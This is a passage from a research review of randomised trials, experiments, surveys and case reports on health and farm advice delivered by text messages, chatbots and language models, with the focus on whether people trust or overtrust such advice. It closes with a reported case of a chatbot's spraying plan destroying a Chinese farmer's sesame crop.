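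The weather service's forecast was wrong again at the start of the 2026 season. On 15 May, the service predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala, at India's southern tip, on 26 May. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that it arrived on 4 June. The service had given a margin of error of four days, so the monsoon came about five days after the latest date in the forecast (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026).

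*June Ends With Large Deficit Rainfall* (Sharma, 2026) reports that rainfall was 40% below normal, the lowest for June since 2014. By early July, farmers had sown about 21% less land than a year earlier, according to *Kharif 2026* (Cropin, 2026), a blog post by a company that sells farm data. The rains improved later in July.

The failed Kerala forecast was separate from the weather service's new AI-based forecasts for individual blocks, which began that May, and is a poor guide to their accuracy. Burlig and colleagues cite research showing that the monsoon's arrival in Kerala is almost uncorrelated with its arrival elsewhere in India. But farmers may not distinguish between two forecasts from the same office, so the Kerala error could lead them to distrust a useful forecast for their own block.

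Apparently no one has yet published a study of how farmers responded to the block forecasts in 2026. The drop in sowing is not evidence that they followed the forecasts, since farmers without irrigation delay sowing in a dry June whatever messages they get. For the same reason, a survey asking whether they had changed their plans would probably have found that most had.

The season could still provide the evidence that the 2025 survey did not. Some of the forecasts for the 3,196 blocks will have been right and others wrong in the same month, partly by chance. Researchers could compare how closely farmers who received accurate forecasts and farmers who received inaccurate ones follow the forecast in 2027, using satellite images to see when they sow. Nearby blocks tend to share the same weather, so researchers would need to allow for having far fewer than 3,196 independent tests.

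## Randomised trials of health messages and chatbots

Trials of health advice sent by phone have mostly found small effects, like the trials of farm messages. Unlike farm advice, health advice often sends people to a nurse or doctor, who may notice a mistake. This safeguard matters more when a language model writes the advice than when experts have checked every message.

### Messages to pregnant women and new mothers

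PROMPTS is a text-message service run by Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit. It sends women appointment reminders and information for their stage of pregnancy, and its helpdesk sorts their questions by urgency. Over 750,000 women had enrolled when researchers tested it with Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), one of the non-profits behind the East African text messages about lime.

The trial assigned 40 health facilities at random and recruited 6,139 pregnant women at them. In half the facilities, staff invited women to join PROMPTS, and about 85% did so. In the other half, fewer than 10% joined on their own, according to IPA's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*. Researchers phoned the women late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth, and combined their answers into six scores:

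| Score | Effect of the invitation, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 0.08 |
| Preparation for the birth | 0.08 |
| Going to routine appointments | 0.07 |
| Care of the newborn | 0.09 |
| Content of care after the birth | 0.06 |
| Seeking care for danger signs | No significant effect |

An effect of 0.08 would move a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. IPA reports that the share of women who had the recommended number of check-ups after the birth was 17% higher than in the comparison group. At 74 cents per woman enrolled, effects of this size could easily be worth paying for.

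The score that did not clearly improve may be the most important one for safety, since a woman who waits too long after a danger sign such as heavy bleeding can die. Its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.08, so the true effect could be zero or about as large as the effects on the other scores. But women's knowledge of danger signs also improved only for pregnancy, not for the period after birth or for newborns, so the messages may have taught the later signs less well.

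All of these results depend on what women said on the phone. PROMPTS told them what they should do, so, like the farmers surveyed about lime, they knew which answers would sound right. A mother may say that she puts her baby to sleep on its back whether or not she does. The reports of better care are also ambiguous, because women who knew what a check-up should include may have asked the nurse for more, or may just have remembered more of what the nurse did. Clinic records could have helped separate these explanations. The trial was also too small to detect effects on health.

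India's Kilkari service, which is larger and simpler, had reached over 10 million subscribers with a recorded call each week from mid-pregnancy until the child's first birthday. In *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022) tested it with 5,095 women in Madhya Pradesh, who were assigned to receive either up to 72 calls or none.

| Outcome | Offered calls | No calls | Statistically significant? |
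| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only breast milk for the first six months | 10.8% | 10.4% | No |
| Breastfed immediately after birth | 68.3% | 71.7% | Yes |
| Used reversible contraception since the birth | 33.7% | 30.0% | Yes |
| Either partner sterilised since the birth | 12.9% | 14.9% | Yes |
| Child had the vaccines due at 10 weeks | 74.8% | 72.0% | Barely |
| Child fully vaccinated at 12 months | 41.7% | 40.5% | No |

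The calls had no detectable effect on the trial's main outcome, which was whether babies were fed only breast milk. The fall in immediate breastfeeding is probably due to chance. Only two of the 72 calls mentioned it, and the researchers compared dozens of outcomes, so a few would differ by this much even if the calls did nothing.

The effect on contraception is more credible, because it was the one secondary outcome in the trial's published plan and family planning took up more of the calls' time than any other topic. However, about 69% of couples in both groups were using some form of family planning. Kilkari seems to have changed which method couples used, with more using condoms and fewer choosing sterilisation. That benefits couples who may want another child, but those who are sure they don't might have been better off with sterilisation, since condoms fail more often.

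### Using AI to choose the message

Two studies tested services in which experts write the advice and software chooses what each person gets. This limits how serious the AI's errors can be, because it may send an activity that is too easy for the child but can't invent a dose.

Fink, McCoy and colleagues (2026) ran the stronger of the two trials, reported in *Digital support systems to improve child development in Peru*. They recruited 2,461 families with babies aged three to nine months in a mostly rural part of the Andes. Families in 72 communities got a parenting chatbot, and those in 19 others got a home visit every two weeks from a trained worker, who brought toys and books. A control group in 68 communities got neither. Each week, the chatbot prompted parents to do activities with their child. The software chose these based on the child's age and development and the parents' feedback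 on earlier activities.

When the children were about two and a half, field workers tested their development directly. Children in the chatbot group scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than the control group (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), and those who got home visits scored 0.17 higher (0.03 to 0.30). The intervals overlap too much to conclude that visits worked better. Over 18 months the chatbot cost about $41 per child and the visits $654.

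These results are more convincing than those of a phone survey because the researchers measured the children and did not tell the field workers which group a family was in. It is less clear that the children gained because their parents followed the chatbot's advice. If parents had done the suggested activities, they should have reported more reading, singing and play. Home visits raised these reports by 0.29 standard deviations, but the chatbot's effect was 0.04 and not statistically significant. Field workers who watched parents with their children saw no significant change either.

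The activities may have changed how parents played without changing how often. Some of the gain may also have come from a printed booklet of activities and flash cards, which staff gave the chatbot families when setting up the service. Fink and colleagues say that use of the chatbot was high, and acknowledge that the trial can't show which parts of the package were necessary. Comparing the chatbot with the booklet alone would have helped separate their effects.

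The second study tested whether choosing messages for each person works better than sending everyone the same ones. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mobile Health Intervention (mDiabetes) to Reduce Diabetes Risk Behaviors* (Chadwick, Jaswal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a WhatsApp service for preventing diabetes among 1,048 adults in rural Karnataka, India. One group got a fixed series of messages, twice a week for six months. The other got two messages a week chosen by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which choices lead to better results. Each week, people in this group were sent two questions about their habits or knowledge, and the software used the answers to choose the next messages.

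The AI made no detectable difference. After six months, 55% of people in the personalised group and 54% in the fixed group said they exercised for at least 30 minutes a day, and average body mass index was about the same. The 95% interval for the effect of personalisation on exercise runs from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 6, so a modest benefit is possible. The researchers also did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with the East African trials, where local soil details did not clearly increase lime purchases.

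The share of people exercising for 30 minutes rose by about 15 percentage points in each group, and Chadwick and colleagues also conclude from this that both versions of the messages worked. But everyone in the study got messages, so it can't show whether the messages caused the rise. Part of the rise may reflect the season, because the first interviews took place between January and March and the last between September and November, when more people reported farm work.

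A minor result of the study gives good reason to doubt surveys that ask people whether advice changed what they did, including the one about India's 2025 monsoon forecasts. At the first interview, about 65% of participants said they had made changes in response to the messages, and almost the same share said so six months later. According to the study's description of its procedure, the messages started only after people had signed up. If the first interview took place before the messages started, most participants were crediting changes to messages they had not yet received.

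### Who keeps getting the advice

*Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries* (Klapow, Zinser and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,293 parents in three countries who enrolled in ParentText, a chatbot that coaches parents over 38 days. Most stopped using it within a week. The study examined how people used the service and had no control group.

| Share of parents still active | Jamaica | Malaysia | Philippines |
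| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 3 | 49% | 68% | 37% |
| Day 7 | 19% | 51% | 13% |
| Day 14 | 8% | 40% | 4% |
| Day 30 | 1% | 8% | 1% |

The median parent stayed for two days and finished one module out of about 20. In Jamaica, 1,114 parents enrolled and about 13 were still active on day 30. Engagement was higher in Malaysia, but only 82 parents took part there.

Suppose that parents benefit only if they stay for a week, and that those who do gain 0.5 standard deviations. In Jamaica, the average gain across everyone who enrolled would then be small, about 0.09, even though a fifth of the parents had gained a lot and the rest nothing. Comparing parents who stayed with those who left wouldn't reliably measure the benefit, because those who stayed may be more motivated or have more free time.

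Leaving is also weak evidence that parents distrusted the advice. In interviews, parents mostly complained about lack of time and the software. The chatbot sent three long messages a day and moved on to new material even if the parent hadn't finished the old. A parent in the Philippines stopped to cook, and when she came back the chatbot no longer recognised her reply. Another said it rejected answers that didn't match its wording down to the apostrophe.

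Other services lost people for different reasons. During the Kilkari trial, 44% of the women changed their SIM card and so stopped getting calls. Those who kept their card tended to be richer and better educated. In Peru, staff could not connect 166 of the 1,174 families in the chatbot group, often because the family had no phone available. These families were poorer and less educated than the rest. So the people who drop out or never start may often be those with the fewest other sources of advice.

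Dropout also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Kilkari's operators found an error in a call, they could not phone a correction to a woman who had since changed her number. Messaging platforms also restricted what ParentText could send to parents who had stopped replying, even though these parents might still be following the advice they got in the first two days.

### Advice written by a language model

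The services described so far sent messages that people had written or checked. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that a language model wrote for each patient. The users were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. They know far more medicine than most patients, so the trial is only indirect evidence about nonexperts. But it is unusually informative about how people rely on advice, because doctors graded both the advice and what the officers did with it.

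The trial took place in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi in 2025. Fifty-two officers used a record system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o read their notes during each consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. Red marked what the model classified as a serious mistake by the officer. Another 51 officers used the same system without the AI.

Among about 9,300 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. Treatment counted as having failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the AI led to between 13 fewer and one more failure per 1,000 patients. A small benefit is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish one.

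Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the officers' notes found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. However, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear change in whether patients with fever got the right antibiotics.

The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, and neutral in 40. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors considered only 284 of these decisions justified.

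Most of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow good advice. Even if they included all 82 cases in which the advice was neutral or worse, and all 195 in which the officer followed it fully, 439 would remain. In each of those, the officer disregarded at least part of the good advice without a good reason that the doctors could see. The officer may have had an unrecorded reason, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Even so, this looks like widespread undertrust, which a trial that measured only patients' health would have missed.

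The alerts are less informative about overtrust. With only 42 cases of doubtful advice, an estimate of how often officers follow such advice could be off by about 15 percentage points. Red alerts are also a select group of cases, and the model may make different mistakes when it gives a green signal.

Twenty-seven patients went to hospital and six died during the trial. Independent reviewers judged that the AI had caused none of these events. Agweyu and colleagues call the AI safe in their summary, but acknowledge in the paper that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

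Community health workers have less training than clinical officers, so they are closer to the nonexpert user, but research on them is at an earlier stage. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record and transcribe health workers' consultations in Rwanda and assess how useful a language model could be. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) examines how frontline workers in Nigeria answered patients' questions with and without ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model. Studies like these can assess the quality of the AI's answers, but not whether patients get better when a health worker acts on them.

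### What a clinic visit can catch

Health messages are safer than farm messages in that a nurse can catch a mistake. A pregnant woman wrongly told by text that her headache is a danger sign loses a morning and some bus fare before a nurse tells her she is fine, whereas nobody checks a wrong pesticide dose before a farmer sprays. Many health messages also mainly encourage people to attend appointments.

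But a nurse can catch only the mistakes that bring people to the clinic. If a chatbot tells the same woman that her headache is nothing to worry about when it is a sign of dangerously high blood pressure, she stays at home and no nurse sees her. Someone told to wait, or to treat a child at home, is in much the same position as the farmer. These questions are common. According to *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), about one in five of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions, and one in seven concerned someone the user cared for. People often asked their questions while clinics were closed.

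Telling people to consult a professional may not be enough either. Most Kilkari calls encourage listeners to ask their local health worker for more information, according to *Another voice in the crowd*, a companion study. In the trial, 25% of women had asked a health worker about family planning since the birth, whether or not they were offered the calls. Women offered the calls were also no more likely than the others to ask about breastfeeding or vaccines.

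The value of a professional's check on a chatbot's advice also depends on the quality of care the professional gives. IPA cites research showing that visits for pregnant women and new mothers often last less than five minutes, which leaves little time to find out what a chatbot has told them. Agweyu and colleagues cite research that found that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries are among people who had already reached the health system.

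Of these studies, only the trial in the Nairobi clinics measured harm from wrong advice. The researchers in the Peru and Kilkari trials expected no harm, which was reasonable for expert-written games and recorded calls about vaccines. Those in Peru did check for side effects and found no clear change in parents' mental health or screen time. PROMPTS might have been a better place to look for harm, since women send its helpdesk their own questions and an answer could be wrong for the woman who asked. But the trial measured whether women did what the service recommended, and it had too few women to detect rare injuries.

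In a trial of a chatbot that patients use on their own, clinicians could grade its answers as they come in. If they found a dangerous answer, they would have to warn the patient at once. The trial would then show how often patients get dangerous advice and how many say they intend to follow it, but it would underestimate the harm the chatbot does when nobody is reading its answers.

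## Experiments and surveys on whether people can tell good advice from bad

The field trials mostly tested advice that somebody had checked, so they include few cases of people following or rejecting wrong advice. Researchers can deliberately show people wrong answers in an online experiment, because nobody will take a pill or spray a field as a result. They can then compare how often people accept right and wrong answers.

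People who accept most of the advice they get are not necessarily relying on it appropriately. It is more informative to compare how often they accept good advice with how often they accept bad advice. The difference is mostly small when people get no feedback on which answers were right.

### Rating medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on a telemedicine site. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, and 56% fell into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group.

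About 100 people took part in each of three experiments, and each person read ten answers. In the first experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing who had written them:

| Average rating (1 to 5, except the first row) | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
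| Judged the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention afterwards | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones but were almost as willing to follow the inaccurate ones. The three kinds of answer do not differ significantly in the last two rows.

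Shekar and colleagues call this overtrust, and they may be right, but a "low accuracy" answer was not necessarily wrong. The physicians rated whether each answer was accurate with a yes, maybe or no, and three maybes and a yes were enough to put an answer in the low group. They also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. So some of the low-accuracy answers may have been only vague, and a participant willing to follow one of those was not making much of a mistake.

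According to the study's abstract, poor answers would also lead people to seek unnecessary medical attention. This seems the least worrying of the results, since the doctor may catch the mistake.

Clear writing probably explains part of the AI's advantage. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for both kinds of AI answer. But clearer answers are not always more accurate. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested ten laypeople and found that they had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete.

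The participants in the experiments by Shekar and colleagues weren't ill, didn't have to act on the answers, and couldn't ask follow-up questions. The experiments also used GPT-3, which is long out of date. Current models make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones no easier to spot, since the wrong answers are as well written as the right ones.

### Where good advice gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each talked to a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever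 they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users but did significantly better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of chatbot users named one, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

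The conversations show where the information went missing:

| A relevant condition appears in... | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The figures fell by an average of about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 from the second to the third. So participants lost more by failing to pick out the right suggestion than by failing to get it.

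Part of the first loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only some of the important symptoms. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more later. Doctors deal with such omissions by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors who had only read the referral letter and taken a history reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

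The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss is the most direct evidence on whether people can tell good suggestions from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

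A few participants did better. One held back some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, a check that needs no medical training. Another judged the suggestions by how confident the chatbot seemed.

Participants who followed the chatbot on everything would often have ended up with the wrong level of care, since the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. When an adviser is only somewhat better than its user, the user gains little by always following it and could gain much more by knowing when it is wrong.

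The illnesses were invented, and participants earned £2.25 whatever they answered. Someone with a real, severe headache would probably ask more questions. But participants had the important details written out for them, while a patient has to work out which symptoms are worth mentioning.

Bean and colleagues ran the study in late 2024, and the models they tested are now old. Newer models could reduce the first loss by asking better questions and the second by giving one clear recommendation. Better medical knowledge alone may not help much, since the tested models already had most of the knowledge these scenarios required. Testing newer models on simulated users would not settle the question, because a language model playing the patient in this study named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

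Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 systems and real users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* gave newer models incomplete messages, but the researchers wrote the messages themselves. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also used written cases without users. The closest study is a completed Chinese trial with 6,360 people that compares a language model with ordinary web searches. It is registered as Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* and has apparently not reported results.

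### When the chatbot argues for a wrong answer

Participants in the medical study had to find one good suggestion among several. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler situation where an AI argues for a single answer. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured whether it could persuade people on the fifth question.

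When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, an AI that had argued for the right answer four times in a row persuaded them 67% of the time in the next discussion, compared with 21% for an AI that had argued for the wrong answer all four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. This may be partly because the questions were unusually tricky. Students who answered them without help in a preliminary study got 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. People may recognise a bad argument more easily on a subject where their intuitions are sound. There is also some evidence that people notice weak reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in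 which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with a poor justification.

Plausible reasons can also make bad advice easier to accept. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), Lit, Crowder and colleagues asked 15 people to set up the security of a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks and, unknown to the participants, bad advice on the last two. Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four some of it and three none.

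They were most suspicious of advice to turn off the screen lock or leave the disk unencrypted, which clashed with what they knew. They generally accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because it seemed reasonable that one program might catch what another missed. (In practice, the programs can interfere with each other.)

This study is valuable because it recorded what people did instead of what they said they would do. However, the written tasks told participants to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice, and the computer wasn't theirs. Some may have been following the experimenters' instructions without trusting the chatbot much.

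### The source and the stakes

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested how people respond to the same advice from different sources. They showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient got advice from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. One patient wanted to lower their cholesterol, and another had chest discomfort. Some participants saw advice that fitted common expectations and others saw advice that didn't.

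Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Describing an AI as a medical specialist therefore did not make its advice more credible. The source affected ratings about as much for chest pain as for cholesterol, so people did not become especially wary of AI when the stakes were higher.

Whether the advice was surprising mattered about as much as who gave it. Expected advice scored 3.46 on average and surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for advice about cholesterol and 0.48 for advice about chest pain.

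In the study by Landrum and colleagues, the expected advice for chest discomfort was to seek emergency care, and the surprising advice was to treat it as acid reflux. They intended the surprising advice to be accurate, and suggest that such advice needs more explanation. But wrongly staying at home can be fatal, whereas an unnecessary hospital visit takes an evening. By the threshold rule, people should want much stronger evidence before accepting the acid reflux advice, so their doubt was reasonable even if the advice was right. An experiment in which the surprising advice was to go to hospital would help distinguish caution from a dislike of surprises.

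Participants seem to have checked the advice against common sense, just as the farmers trusted a chatbot more when it agreed with their own experience. This kind of check also protected some people in the security study.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether people prefer human or machine advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people advice on tasks such as forecasting how popular a song would be. People followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other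 people.

One explanation is that Dietvorst and colleagues let people see the model's mistakes and Logg and colleagues did not. The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this explanation well. Reliance on the AI started high and fell only when feedback showed that it had been wrong. People usually keep using a service after seeing its mistakes, though. Indian coffee farmers answered somewhat fewer forecast calls after a false alarm, but most kept listening.

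Expertise also seems to affect how much people rely on advice. Logg and colleagues found that people who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The clinical officers in Nairobi who disregarded good alerts may be another example. But expertise does not reliably prevent overtrust. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin conditions without warning them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong.

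The type of task only partly explains whether people trust AI. They trust it less on personal matters than on factual ones, but their preferences also vary within medicine. Participants who knew the source preferred a nurse to an AI, while those who didn't preferred AI answers to doctors' answers.

A simpler explanation for some of the disagreement is that the human adviser differs from study to study. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the human advisers were other participants, and people followed them 65% of the time, compared with 83% for the AI. In the study by Landrum and colleagues, the human adviser was a licensed nurse. People may well prefer a professional to a machine, and a machine to a stranger with no special knowledge. If so, whether a farmer is willing to rely on a chatbot will depend partly on whether she would otherwise ask an agronomist or a pesticide seller.

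None of these explanations covers every result. To compare them properly, researchers would need to recruit both experts and laypeople for a single experiment that varies the human adviser's qualifications and whether participants see mistakes.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Surveys reach far more people than experiments but mostly measure what people say. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for health information, including 18% who trusted them very much. For personal relationships, 38% trusted them at least somewhat. People trusted chatbots less than experts, web searches and (on most topics) friends and family, but more than newspapers and social media.

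The odds of trusting chatbots were about three to four and a half times as high for weekly users as for other people. Weekly users may trust chatbots because they have had good experiences with them, or they may use chatbots because they already trusted them. Under the theory discussed earlier, users who had a bad experience may also have stopped using chatbots, leaving the satisfied ones.

Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose an accessible source they trust enough over one they trust more but can't easily reach, such as a doctor at midnight.

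People report following much of the advice they get from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK discuss their health, career or relationships with an AI, usually for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed such problems with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks afterwards, and the rate was still 60% for high-stakes advice on severe problems. The study found no lasting improvement in well-being. Some participants may have exaggerated, as some Kenyan farmers did about lime, and others may have counted advice to do what they already planned to do.

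Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured both people's trust in their advisers and their decisions about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. However, average donations did not differ significantly between the groups, at £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

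This result leaves open whether trust affects behaviour. When ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended an amount, the averages were almost the same (£36.70 and £35.90), so people who followed either would have donated about the same. ChatGPT also endorsed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that mostly agrees with people can earn their trust without changing what they do. To find out whether trust leads to reliance, researchers would have to make the advisers recommend clearly different amounts.

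Research on health chatbots has the same gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, finds that the studies of symptom checking mostly measured what people intended to do, and that few observed whether anyone followed the advice or went to a doctor.

### People whom online panels miss

Most of these participants were students or members of online panels, who are used to reading and typing on a screen. In the UK survey, 59% had a degree, 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey that Enock and Margetts cite. Many users of health advice are quite different. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an older American survey in which 36% of adults had basic or below basic health literacy.

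Research suggests that some users in India start out with far more faith in AI. Kapania and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459. About 79% of survey respondents were willing to accept AI decisions. The researchers describe users who gave AI authority without much evidence that it worked, and who forgave its mistakes or blamed themselves for them. Self-blame would seriously hinder learning, because a farmer who thinks she must have misapplied the fertiliser will not lower her opinion of the advice, however often it fails.

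Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *It cannot do all of my work*, interviewed 21 community health workers in rural India after showing them a video of an imagined app that diagnosed pneumonia. The workers generally knew little about AI but were keen on the app. They had no chance to see it make a mistake, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how they would use it at work. This study and the survey by Kapania and colleagues also came before ChatGPT, and the survey reached only people who were already online.

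It is unclear whether people with little schooling would do better or worse with a chatbot than the participants in the British medical experiment. They might leave out more symptoms, especially if they had to type in a second language, and find it harder to choose among several suggestions. However, the control group could search the web and read what it found. A mother who can't do either might gain from a chatbot that is no better than a web search, if she can use it by voice and it is right more often than the advice she would otherwise get. An experiment with such users should therefore compare the chatbot with the neighbour, drug seller or health worker they would otherwise ask.

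## Audits and case reports: how wrong advice arises and spreads

In most of these experiments, wrong advice had no consequences for the participants. Case reports describe people who acted on a chatbot's advice in real life and were harmed. Audits, in which experts or other software grade a chatbot's answers, measure how often the answers are wrong, but not how often people act on them.

### A sesame field in Chuzhou

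Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, China, began using an AI chatbot in 2025. At first he only half believed it. But its answers about when to spray and fertilise seemed sound, so he began asking it about everything and eventually did whatever it advised, according to 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a reprint of a Litchi News report.

Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that on 10 July 2026 Wu asked a chatbot how to clear weeds from his rice, and then how to get rid of weeds and insects together in his sesame. When he added that he wanted to spray by drone, the chatbot produced a complete aerial spraying plan that combined two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, with two insecticides. Wu sprayed the mixture over 150 mu (about 10 hectares) of sesame. By the next day, the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

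Fomesafen kills broadleaf plants, including sesame. A local pesticide dealer told reporters that it was meant for soybean fields and should not be sprayed on sesame. A technician said that it could be used around some other crops, but only if aimed at the weeds, which a drone spraying the whole field cannot do. When Wu asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, it also named fomesafen. Haloxyfop kills grasses, so the two herbicides together would suit a soybean field with both broadleaf and grass weeds. Perhaps the chatbot gave Wu a mixture meant for soybeans, but nobody has confirmed this.

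A customer-service worker at the company said that the chatbot had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. The worker added that the company would look for the source of the mistake and had recorded Wu's loss. Wu said he would have avoided the loss if the chatbot had told him to be careful. The conversation did have a warning in small print at the top that AI-generated content might be wrong and that users should verify it, but he had never noticed it.

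A year of good answers about sowing and fertiliser was weak evidence that the chatbot would be right about a mixture of four chemicals (see the section on theory). Wu's trust in the chatbot only partly explains what happened. He also didn't test the mixture first, though he could have done so easily, unlike most of the farmers described so far. It showed its effect within a day, so he could have sprayed a single mu and looked at it the next morning.

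Some details remain uncertain. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* reports an estimated loss of 150,000 yuan, a little over $20,000. The estimate is exactly 1,000 yuan per mu, so it is probably based on a rule of thumb. The Star also reports that technicians inspected the fields, but in the Litchi News report the dealer and the technician only explained how the herbicide works. Nobody has publicly confirmed which chatbot Wu used, according to *Incident 1654* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

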